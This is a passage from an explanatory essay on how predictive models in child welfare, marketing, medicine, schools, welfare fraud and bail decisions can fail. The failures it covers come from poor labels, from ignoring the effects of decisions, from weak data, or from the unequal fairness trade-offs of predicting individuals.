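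These results are strong evidence against the ordinary model but weaker evidence for its replacement. An AUC of 0.62 is low for decisions about children's safety, and nobody used either model to screen calls in this study. Social workers also decide which children to remove from home, so the comparison depends on their judging risk competently. The method works only if the records contain most of what the call workers knew, which Coston and colleagues find reasonable but cannot test.

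The choice of question also restricted the choice of label. Earlier models for the same purpose predicted removal from home, which is arguably closer to serious harm than a repeat call is. But removal happens only after an investigation, so it can't be used to measure what happens without one. Coston and colleagues had to use repeat calls instead, and those depend on who notices a problem and decides to report it. Fixing the question therefore made the label worse in one respect, which is easy to miss if one treats the two problems separately.

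Decision dependency can also mislead a bias audit. Coston and colleagues imagine a class where everyone who gets tutoring passes the exam, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor would seem to raise more false alarms about boys, because the tutored boys passed. In the Allegheny data, the model trained on screened-out calls looked poorly calibrated by race when the team used recorded outcomes, partly because workers were more likely to investigate cases involving Black families. It looked well calibrated when the team used the doubly robust estimates.

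### Offers to customers who might leave

A child welfare agency has a duty to find the children in most danger, so the risk a child faces without an investigation is a natural target for its model. A company has no such duty to the customers most likely to leave, but firms have long built models of "churn", the rate at which customers leave, and sent retention offers to the customers with the highest scores. Eva Ascarza, a marketing professor at Harvard Business School, tested this practice in her 2018 paper "Retention Futility".

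Ascarza used two field experiments, summarized in the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for “Retention Futility”*. A mobile phone company in the Middle East texted customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up their accounts, and a membership organization in North America added a gift to its renewal letters. In each experiment, only some customers got the incentive. Ascarza then used random forests, which average many decision trees, to estimate how the effect varied with customers' past behaviour and other characteristics. Targeting the customers most sensitive to the offer, instead of those most likely to leave, reduced churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the customers most likely to leave increased churn.

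Neither company tested the two targeting rules against each other. Grewal (2019), in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*, explains that the comparison came from simulations using the experimental data. The experiments make these simulations fairly trustworthy because any group of customers a rule would select includes some who got the incentive and some who didn't. Still, the figures are estimates, and they come from two incentives at two organizations. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* provides more direct evidence from two field experiments. Campaigns that used its method, which ranks customers by the extra profit an intervention would bring, made significantly more money than campaigns based on competing models.

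Even a helpful message can drive customers away. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* reports a large field experiment in which a company encouraged some customers to switch to the plan that would cost them least. Over the next three months, 10 per cent of these customers left, compared with 6 per cent of those who got no recommendation. Perhaps the message prompted people to think about a contract they had been renewing out of habit. A company can't foresee this effect from a risk score, because the score contains no information about how customers respond to being contacted.

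Targeting customers by risk can still work. *Target the Ego or Target the Group* reports a randomized trial at a large telecommunications company in which putting customers likely to leave on a list for phone calls lowered their churn by 1.9 percentage points from 17.2 per cent. Making the same number of calls to more persuadable customers might have worked better, but the 1.9-point figure doesn't show whether it would have.

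### Risk and benefit in public services

More than thirty researchers have tried to generalize this criticism in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). They argue that installing a prediction model in an agency is a policy change and should be designed and tested as one. The usual setup includes only features and an outcome, so they add the decision that comes between the two. Developers then have to say how a prediction will change what staff do and how that will affect people's lives. The researchers think leaving out the decision helps explain why systems with decent predictions, such as Wisconsin's school dropout warnings, can have little or no effect on outcomes.

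Liu and colleagues' clearest example is an American programme that requires some unemployed people to attend job-search services and training. States predict how long each claimant will stay on benefits and require those with the longest predicted stays to attend. One evaluation they discuss improved on other states' prediction models but found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Improving the forecast further would have done little to get the services to the people who would gain from them.

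Liu and colleagues' own analysis of Cook County, Illinois, is less clear-cut. For a time the county recommended supervised release before trial, which meant electronic monitoring, for defendants with high predicted risks of missing court or committing a new crime. Supervision seemed to prevent slightly more missed court dates among higher-risk defendants, which gives some support to ranking by risk. But at similar levels of risk, the estimated effect was larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for others, so a single risk threshold put some people under surveillance who gained less from it. Ranking by estimated effect instead could lead to decisions that differ by race. Liu and colleagues don't recommend a policy based on these figures. They say that anyone who thinks higher-risk people deserve more scrutiny should defend that view on moral grounds and not present it as efficiency.

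### Predictions that come true because people act on them

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that checking whether a model stays accurate after deployment can give developers exactly the wrong answer about whether they posed the right question.

Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live long enough to make it worthwhile. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, but they also respond better to radiotherapy.

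Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and has always treated everyone. Sixty of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group survive for six months. Without radiotherapy, 60 and 20 would survive. The model correctly predicts survival rates of 60 and 40 per cent, and the hospital stops treating anyone whose predicted chance is below 50 per cent. Now only the slow-growing group gets radiotherapy, which doesn't help them, and 20 more people in the fast-growing group die. Because the gap between the groups' survival rates has grown, the model separates survivors from non-survivors better, and its AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

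Conversely, a model's AUC may fall because using the model helps patients. If doctors give an effective heart drug to the patients with the highest predicted risk, the drug will prevent some of the predicted heart attacks, which can lower the AUC. A hospital that withdrew the model because of that drop would make its patients worse off. To interpret a change in AUC, one has to know whom doctors treated before, whom they treat now and whether the predicted event is good or bad.

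In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration (whether predicted probabilities match observed rates) would have revealed a change, because the model still predicts 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20 per cent of them survive. But good calibration doesn't mean a model is useful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then using it either changed no one's treatment or changed it only for people on whom the treatment has no effect.

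The proofs cover a simple case, with one two-valued feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Simulations produced harmful self-fulfilling predictions without extreme treatment effects, and in some of them the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The paper used no patient data, so it shows that the harm is possible and easy to overlook, but does not show that it is common. The practice it describes does exist, since doctors use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies an artificial lung to patients with less than a 10 per cent chance of survival. If the technology improved, the hospital might never find out that some of these patients could now live, because none of them would receive it.

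*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses a partial remedy, which is to give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, though this leaves less data. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers don't have it. They object that American and European medical regulators' guidance on monitoring such software is mostly about predictive performance.

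### When ranking by risk is good enough

Critics of the causal approach can reply that it replaces a modest question with one that often can't be answered. Estimating uplift requires either an experiment or an assumption that nobody can check. A phone company can easily randomize who gets a text message, but a hospital can't ethically send pneumonia patients home at random.

This reply is partly right, but ordinary prediction has the same difficulty. A hospital that uses E[Y | X] to decide whom to send home assumes that past treatment made no difference to who died. That is also a causal assumption, and it was plainly false in the pneumonia case. Training on untreated patients replaces it with a weaker assumption, that the records contain the reasons doctors treated some people and not others. This may be false too, but the developers have to state it, and doctors can then point out what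 the records leave out.

The stronger part of the reply is that estimates of uplift are noisy. An effect is the difference between two rates, and it is usually much smaller than either. In the phone-call trial, churn fell by 1.9 points from 17.2 per cent. For an effect of that size to be even twice its standard error, a company would need about 3,000 customers who got a call and 3,000 who didn't. To rank customers by uplift, it would need roughly that many for each kind of customer it wanted to tell apart, though a model can need fewer if it pools similar kinds. A precise ranking by risk may well work better than a ranking by uplift that is mostly noise.

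Sometimes a good prediction is enough to make the decision. Liu and colleagues borrow the example of a person deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it doesn't affect the rain, and everyone knows what an umbrella does, so only the forecast matters. They think cash aid to prevent homelessness in Los Angeles may come close to this, if the sum is large enough to keep almost any recipient housed. The programme then only has to find the people who would otherwise lose their homes.

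Ranking by risk also works when an intervention prevents roughly the same share of bad outcomes in everyone. If that share is k, then E[Y(1) | X] = (1 − k) E[Y(0) | X], and the reduction in risk is k × E[Y(0) | X], so the people at highest risk without the intervention gain the most from it. Cholesterol-lowering drugs may work this way, since doctors expect patients at high risk of heart disease to benefit more than patients at low risk. The phone company's offer does not, because it prevents none of the departures among customers moving abroad and three-quarters of those among wavering customers. A small randomized pilot can help an organization find out which case it is in. The pilot only has to check whether the effect is larger in the high-risk group than in the low-risk one, not estimate it for every kind of person.

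An organization may also prefer to help the people in most danger even when others would gain more. Many people think the worst-off have the strongest claim on public help, and Liu and colleagues accept this as a good reason to rank by risk, provided the agency says openly that it is doing so. An agency with that aim still needs E[Y(0) | X] rather than E[Y | X]. A family that kept its home last year because a caseworker stepped in can look safe in the records, and a model trained on those records would move the family down the list.

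## The view that some decisions should not rest on predicting individuals

Replacing a label and estimating the effect of a decision can both improve a system in which a model scores individuals and an institution treats them according to their scores. Some critics object to using such systems at all, at least for decisions with serious consequences. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that the public should regard them as illegitimate until their developers have justified them. Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, also helped write the textbook that uses the term "predictive optimization".

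### Three conditions and seven objections

A system counts as predictive optimization if it uses machine learning, predicts a future outcome for individuals, and feeds into decisions about those individuals. A college meets all three conditions if it uses machine learning to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admits the applicants with the highest predictions. A college that admits everyone above a fixed test score doesn't qualify, because it uses no machine learning. Training a model to copy admissions officers doesn't qualify either, because the model predicts no future outcome. Ranking high schools by how well their graduates do also falls outside the definition, because it evaluates schools rather than individuals.

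Wang and colleagues gathered 387 reports, articles and web pages, including the top 100 New York Times search results for "algorithm", papers from a leading machine learning conference, and data competitions with prizes above $50,000. They found 47 possible examples and picked eight that were still in use, had enough documentation to examine, and affected many people in important ways. The eight include COMPAS, which scores defendants awaiting trial; a tool for screening calls to Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline; HireVue's scores for job applicants; and Optum's health-cost algorithm.

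Two of their seven objections are already familiar: the target may not match the construct, and a correct prediction may not lead to a good decision. The other five would remain even if developers fixed both problems.

Developers often train a model on one population and sell it for use on another. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those records, so courts there that follow its thresholds detain too many people. Social outcomes are also hard to predict. A linear model with two features was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which had access to 137, and so were people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

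People also change their behaviour in response to a score. One proposal for allocating kidneys would have ranked patients by how many years a transplant was likely to give them. Younger patients would have ranked higher, so people with kidney disease would have had less incentive to protect their remaining kidney function. And people need a way to challenge mistakes. A glitch in the Allegheny tool produced wrong scores for some families, who couldn't ask for a correction because they didn't know about the error.

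The remaining objection is that even a calibrated tool can have unequal error rates across groups. Suppose such a tool gives every defendant a reoffending risk of either 60 or 10 per cent, and a court detains everyone with the higher score. In one group of 100 people, 80 get the higher score. About 50 of the 100 would reoffend, 48 of them with the higher score and 2 with the lower. Of the 50 who would not, the court detains 32, or 64 per cent. In a second group of 100, only 20 people get the higher score and about 20 would reoffend. Of the 80 who would not, the court detains 8, or 10 per cent. A given score indicates the same risk in both groups, but people who would not reoffend are more than six times as likely to be detained if they belong to the first. Wang and colleagues cite proofs that calibrated algorithms can't in general equalize such errors when the groups' underlying reoffending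 rates differ.

They accept that developers can address most of these problems, but argue that each repair removes part of what the institution was paying for. Estimating the effects of decisions takes local experiments and, for loans, years of waiting, so the vendor can no longer sell a ready-made product. A real right of appeal requires staff and explanations, which reduce the savings. A better label for Optum's algorithm would address one of the seven objections.

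The evidence is thinner than "seven flaws in eight systems" suggests. Wang and colleagues mark 34 of the 56 verdicts as resting on partial or circumstantial evidence, often because the developer discloses little. They also chose the eight systems for the severity of their effects. The study is good evidence that the same problems recur in consequential systems, but it can't show how often such systems do more harm than good. This is presumably why Wang and colleagues draw a conclusion about the burden of proof instead of calling for a ban. They object little to a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday. Their demands are strictest for governments, for institutions that people can't avoid, and for decisions that impose a burden, such as detention, instead of offering an opportunity.

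### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012 Wisconsin's education department began giving schools a score for every student in grades 5 to 8 that estimates the student's chance of finishing high school on time. Counsellors use the scores mainly to decide which new high school students to look at first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied about 215,000 eighth-graders whose graduation records could be checked.

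The scores ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97 per cent of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of those labelled moderate-risk and just under 70 per cent of those labelled high-risk. But the scores underestimated students' chances of graduating, especially for white students. Among students who actually had an 80 per cent chance, white students scored around 0.35 and non-white students around 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached these white students before non-white students with the same chance of graduating.

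To find out whether the labels helped anyone, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity, a method that compares people just on either side of a cutoff. The department added a margin of about 0.03 to each score and labelled the student high-risk if the total was below 0.785. A student with a score of 0.754 therefore got a high-risk label, while one with 0.756 got a moderate-risk label, although the two were practically identical. Any jump in graduation rates at that point should come from the label and whatever help it triggered. With Y equal to 1 for students who graduate on time, the quantity to estimate is

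τ = E[Y(high) − Y(moderate) | score at the cutoff]

The estimate was 4.8 percentage points, based on 1,888 students close to the cutoff, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. A gain of 5 points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the data are also compatible with no gain. The method can't estimate the effect on students far below the cutoff, who may have needed help most. An earlier federal trial in 73 schools found that early warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but didn't change the other outcomes measured.

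Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin had needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the features and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, spending and average test scores. They tested both on about 40,000 students kept out of training and looked at the 11 per cent each model put at highest risk, the same share the state labels high-risk. The on-time graduation rate was 61 per cent among the students the full model picked and 68 per cent among those the school-level model picked.

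If help raises every student's chance of graduating by 5 points, the full model's list and the school-level list, each of about 4,400 students, would both yield 220 extra graduates. This tie depends on the effect being the same for everyone. If help instead prevented one dropout in eight, the full model's list would yield about 215 extra graduates and the school-level list about 176. Perdomo and colleagues saw no sign that the effect varied much between groups of students, but their interval was so wide that they could easily have missed such variation.

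School-level information did nearly as well because Wisconsin's districts are so segregated by income. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts. A list of schools also lets the state offer help that can't be given to one student alone, such as smaller classes, and Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it gives the state a more practical way to raise graduation rates. Struggling students in good schools are at a disadvantage because the school-level model ranks them low, although their counsellors probably have more time for them. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying the result to places as different from Wisconsin as New York City.

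### Better forecasts or more caseworkers

Even where individual predictions help, improving them may not be the best use of money. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, consider an agency that wants to find the worst-off share β of a population and can afford to screen a share α. They measure success by V, the share of the worst-off whom the agency screens, and compare two ways to raise it:

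prediction-access ratio = (gain in V from screening more people) / (gain in V from predicting better)

They tested this on German records covering 274,515 jobseekers. Their model explained 15 per cent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed (an R² of 0.15), which is typical for social outcomes. Out of every 1,000 new spells of unemployment, about 150 last more than a year. An office that screens the 100 people with the longest predicted spells will find 42 of those 150, and if it screens 250, it will find 84. It would have to screen about 400 to find three-quarters of them.

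The comparison with better prediction is easiest to see in the simplified version of the problem, where outcomes and errors follow normal distributions. There

V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share of the population into a cutoff and Φ₂ is the chance that two variables with correlation √R² both fall below their cutoffs. With α at 0.10, β at 0.15 and R² at 0.15, the formula gives 23 per cent, a little below the 28 per cent in the real data. Raising R² to 0.25 would lift the share found to about 29 per cent. Keeping the old model and screening 20 per cent of people would lift it to 40 per cent. The ratio is therefore a little over 3, so the office should hire more caseworkers unless the extra screening costs more than three times as much as the better model.

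Waiting for more accurate predictions can itself do harm. Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, use a mathematical model to show that the people most likely to drop out or lose their homes tend to do so early, and those who remain are harder to rank. The ranking can therefore get worse even as each individual prediction improves.

Predicting individuals can still be useful. An office that screened 100 of the 1,000 cases at random would find only about 15 of the 150, so even a weak model nearly triples the number. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found that improvements in prediction help most when a system has almost no predictive ability or is already close to perfect. Their measure treats a needless screening as harmless, which is reasonable for job counselling but not for detention or a fraud investigation.

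### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to investigate fewer welfare applicants while catching more of the applications with serious errors. More than half of the city's investigations of applicants were finding nothing wrong. Dutch officials had good reason to worry about needless investigations, because an earlier national system for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents. The government resigned over that scandal in 2021.

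Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw obtained the model and its test data, as they describe in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city had chosen a type of model that let staff inspect how it worked. It used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city consulted Deloitte and its own data protection officer, who approved. It also consulted a council of welfare recipients and advocates, who got some features removed but still wanted the experiment stopped.

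The label recorded what investigators had concluded in about 3,400 past investigations. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the Dutch government's public entry for the system, describes the model's output as whether an application is "research-worthy", meaning worth investigating, which isn't the same as fraudulent. Like a recorded stroke, the label depended on human decisions, here a caseworker's suspicion and an investigator's findings, so the model could learn any bias in either.

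In the first tests, in 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants of non-Western nationality as those of Western nationality. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women. The team reweighted the training data so that non-Western applicants with errors counted for less and Western applicants with errors for more. After that, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers.

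The improvement didn't last. Between April and July 2023, the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at choosing whom to flag. It was also now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women. Some of the team wanted another year to work on it, but in November the city official in charge of social affairs ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The register entry, though marked "out of use", still describes the model as better than staff at picking applications to investigate.

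Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had called the flaws "unfixable" before the pilot began. The outcome fits that prediction, but it also has a more ordinary explanation. A model that does no better than the staff it assists would fail however the problem was formulated. Smart Check may not even meet Wang and colleagues' definition of predictive optimization, because an error in an application already exists when the model scores it. De Zwart also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That algorithm would also have to guess about individuals, so his objection seems to be less to prediction than to using it to decide whom to suspect.

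Dropping the model also left the caseworkers' bias in place. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to the old process was itself a decision. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

### People predict too

The main reply to the sceptics starts with Berkers's point. A judge who refuses bail is also predicting what a defendant will do, but without publishing an error rate. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Mullainathan and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm, using more than 750,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Their main outcome was whether a released defendant failed to appear in court, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk.

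Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if they had been released. The researchers partly got around this because some judges are much more lenient than others and cases reach them more or less at random. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, and had the algorithm choose which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. Because all these defendants had gone free, the records showed how each one had behaved. The algorithm chose better than the stricter judges. Judges had released 48.5 per cent of the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants, whose predicted risk was 62.6 per cent. In a wider simulation, which had to estimate some of the missing outcomes, the algorithm could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more failures to appear.

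An algorithm can seem to beat judges because researchers score both on the one outcome the algorithm predicts, while the judges are also trying to prevent violence or treat racial groups fairly. Kleinberg and colleagues call these other aims omitted payoffs. They checked several and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This is a strong answer to the charge that the comparison was unfair to judges, but it covers only the payoffs that the researchers thought of and could measure. The target may still leave something out, which is the problem the label view is about.

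Wang and colleagues have a different objection to pretrial prediction, which the bail results don't affect. Simply reminding defendants of their court dates reduces missed appearances, but a project designed to decide whom to jail will never compare jail with a reminder. There is also some evidence from real courts. After New Jersey moved from cash bail to risk assessment in 2017, pretrial detention fell by 67 per cent, but Liu and colleagues caution that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of the wider reforms that often accompany them.

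The bail study is one of a long series of comparisons between statistical rules and human judgement, which *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces back to the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners one point for each of 21 favourable factors. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, as did 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. Burgess then compared a cutoff of ten points with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. His method's predictions of success on parole were correct 86 per cent of the time, against 85 and 80 per cent for the psychiatrists. Its predictions of violation were correct 51 per cent of the time, against 30 and 51 per cent. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while his method had to classify everyone. In a later review of 136 comparisons, statistical rules were clearly better in 46 per cent,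 about equal in 48 per cent and clearly worse in fewer than 6 per cent.

Recht thinks this result follows almost automatically from how people set up the comparison. If there are only a few possible outcomes, the expert and the statistical rule have the same machine-readable data, and the score is an average over many cases, then the best prediction for any case depends only on the rate among similar cases, which is what the rule estimates. An expert may notice something that the data leave out. Paul Meehl, the psychologist who made the case for statistical rules in 1954, gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on nine Fridays out of ten but has just broken a leg. Meehl proposed counting how often the expert's hunches turn out right, which again means judging by averages.

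The result depends on the rule continuing to work as the population changes, and Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay the same for decades although they lose their accuracy within years. Such a rule also can't answer open-ended questions, such as what would help a particular family. Even a rule that is more accurate on average may not satisfy the people it misjudges. In earlier work on hip and knee replacements, Kleinberg and others estimated that giving the riskiest tenth of operations to healthier patients would avoid 10,512 futile surgeries. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived. Wang and colleagues doubt that patients would accept almost four such errors for each futile surgery avoided.

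### Sharing out scarce help

Somebody still has to decide who gets the operation, the counsellor or the housing voucher. Wang and colleagues suggest lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard, or broad categories that everyone can understand. American states used categories for the first Covid-19 vaccines, putting older people and health workers near the front, partly because of risk and, for health workers, partly as a reward for their service. People could argue about the order and plan around it, which would have been much harder with a private score for each person.

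Deciding by category can also harm people. Categories ignore most of what an agency knows about a person, and well-organized groups can lobby to be included. A lottery is fair in one sense, but it gives a person in desperate need the same chance as someone who barely qualifies. When help is scarce and does not harm those who receive it, the German figures are a serious argument for using even a weak prediction, though not necessarily one from a complex model. In the same data, a decision tree small enough to print on one sheet of paper identified only 1 to 8 per cent less of the target group than the full model.

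There is also evidence that programmes using prediction can work. Liu and colleagues report a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the whole advising programme, so it can't separate the effect of knowing which students were at risk from the effect of having advisers who could help them.

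## The view that data, accuracy and adoption cause more failures

People who hold the fourth view believe most failures are like Amsterdam's, where the model did no better than the caseworkers. They think many systems don't do what their developers claim, and that it is premature to ask whether the developers chose the right goal when the system can't achieve the one they chose.

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, made this case at length. They complained that even critics of AI tend to assume it works. Research on fairness, for example, often looks for a compromise between fairness and accuracy, which presumes that there is an accurate model to start from. They made the same complaint about the fear that AI systems will pursue badly specified objectives, since it presumes that developers can get a system to carry out any objective they state clearly.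 (They had in mind the products of the previous ten years.)

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" takes 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself failed, drawn from a journalists' database of more than 800, and sorts them into four classes. One class is impossible tasks. A photograph of a face contains no information about whether the person is a criminal, and predictive policing would need accurate records of when and where crimes happen, which nobody has. Another class is engineering failures, which come from how developers design, build or test a system. Idaho, for example, set disability assistance with a formula built on records so full of errors that the state first had to throw out two-thirds of them.

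Other systems fail after deployment, under conditions their developers didn't plan for. Las Vegas police, for example, used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches. The last class is communication failures, including deception. The start-up ScaleFactor claimed its AI could replace small firms' accountants, but dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand.

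These cases show that basic failures are common and can ruin lives. They don't show that such failures outnumber badly chosen targets, because the taxonomy lists kinds of failure without counting them, and a system that accurately predicts the wrong thing is less likely to make the news as a breakdown. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) later reprinted the taxonomy for general-purpose AI, and added that testers have trouble designing evaluations that represent real use. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) counts 125 failures caused by "skills", which are packaged instructions that an AI agent loads for a type of task. Faults in how the skill carried out the task accounted for 86 of them. The category closest to solving the wrong problem, in which the agent applied a skill to a task it didn't fit, accounted for only 2. But the researchers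 studied functional failures, so their sample may have left out skills that smoothly did the wrong thing.

### Data cascades

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google (2021) traced many failures to the low status of data work. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, they interviewed 53 people in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who were building AI for purposes such as cancer detection, road safety and wildlife protection. Their term "data cascade" means a data problem that causes larger problems later in a project. Of the 53, 92 per cent had experienced at least one, and 45.3 per cent had experienced two or more in a single project.

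The most common trigger, which 54.7 per cent described, was messy physical conditions. Developers trained models on clean images, but in use, wind moved the cameras or a drop of oil on a lens looked like cancer. Such problems could take two or three years to emerge. Another 43.4 per cent had problems because developers made decisions about data without knowing enough about the subject. One Indian team built a model to predict where poachers would strike, but patrollers told the team that the predictions were wrong. The data turned out to be missing most poaching attacks.

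Conflicting incentives affected 32.1 per cent. A health worker in India said the salary was 3,000 rupees a month whether or not the data was good. Poor documentation affected 20.8 per cent, including a robotics team that lost four months of data because collaborators had changed its format.

The 92 per cent figure shows that nearly all the practitioners interviewed had suffered from bad data. It doesn't show how many of their projects failed because of it, since a cascade could mean anything from wasted effort to an abandoned project. The figure also comes from practitioners' own accounts, and the researchers found many of their interviewees through personal contacts.

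### Would a perfect predictor have succeeded?

Most failed projects have several things wrong with them, so a list of faults doesn't show which one mattered. One way to narrow this down is to ask whether the project would have succeeded with the same label, decision and staff but a model that always predicted the label correctly. If so, the trouble was in the data or the model. If not, more accurate predictions of that label could not have saved it.

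The answer can be a matter of degree. Let V(r) be the benefit the real model brings, V(Y) the benefit of predicting the label perfectly, and V(Y\*) the benefit of knowing the construct itself. Then

V(Y\*) − V(r) = [V(Y\*) − V(Y)] + [V(Y) − V(r)]

The first bracket is the loss from the choice of label, and the second is the loss from imperfect prediction. The school district would have found 200 students if it had known who needed help, but it found 100 by predicting referrals perfectly, so the whole loss of 100 came from the label. If the model had found only 70 of the referred students, the loss would have been 130, with 100 from the label and 30 from prediction. The hospital algorithm that predicted cost also fails the test, because a better forecast of cost would not have corrected its bias.

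The equation doesn't capture failures that occur because staff don't use the predictions. If the counsellor never opens the list, all three values are zero and there is no loss to divide up. A project that fails even with a perfect predictor therefore needs a further check of whether the staff could have done any good if they had known the truth.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's severe response to an infection. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

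Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At a commonly used threshold, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. Only about 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Alerts are most useful for patients with sepsis whom doctors have not given timely antibiotics, and the model caught only 183 of them.

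Raji and colleagues treat this as a failure of testing, and there is evidence for that. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of more than 900,000 cases and put the model's AUC at 0.65. A study of nine hospitals, summarized in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Proper testing at other hospitals would have revealed both problems before so many of them installed the model.

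The low figures came partly from the label, though, and testing would not have explained them. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, described the problem in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model was therefore learning to predict when doctors would recognize sepsis, and Singh pointed out that "clinicians miss sepsis."

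The model's features also included antibiotics, which can inflate a score. If 100 of 2,000 patients have sepsis, and doctors give antibiotics to all of them and to 100 of the others, a model that flags everyone on antibiotics will have an AUC of about 0.97. An hour before the prescriptions, the same model can't distinguish the patients with sepsis from the others, so its AUC is 0.5.

Something similar seems to have happened in practice. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults that compared the model's predictions at different stages of a hospital stay. Its AUC was 0.87 over the whole stay, 0.62 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and only 0.53 before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspected that the health data partly reflected which patients doctors already thought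 might have sepsis.

Whether a perfect predictor of Epic's label would have succeeded depends on when it makes its predictions. If it identified on the first day the patients whom doctors would later treat and bill for sepsis, it would be very valuable, because treatment could start sooner. It would still miss patients whose sepsis no doctor ever recognized. If these were 20 of every 100 patients with sepsis, the perfect predictor would find the other 80. The real model found 33 of every 100 in the Michigan test, so 20 of the 67 it missed would be due to the label and 47 to poor prediction. Poor prediction would be the larger cause as long as doctors overlooked fewer than about a third of cases.

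But a model can also match Epic's labels perfectly by flagging sepsis only after the prescription, when the alert is useless. More records wouldn't have fixed this, and Epic had already used data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. As part of formulating the problem, the developers needed to decide how late in a patient's stay a prediction would still be useful and judge the model only on what it could know by then. The sepsis model was therefore both inaccurate and built to solve the wrong problem, and its inaccuracy came partly from how Epic had set up the task.

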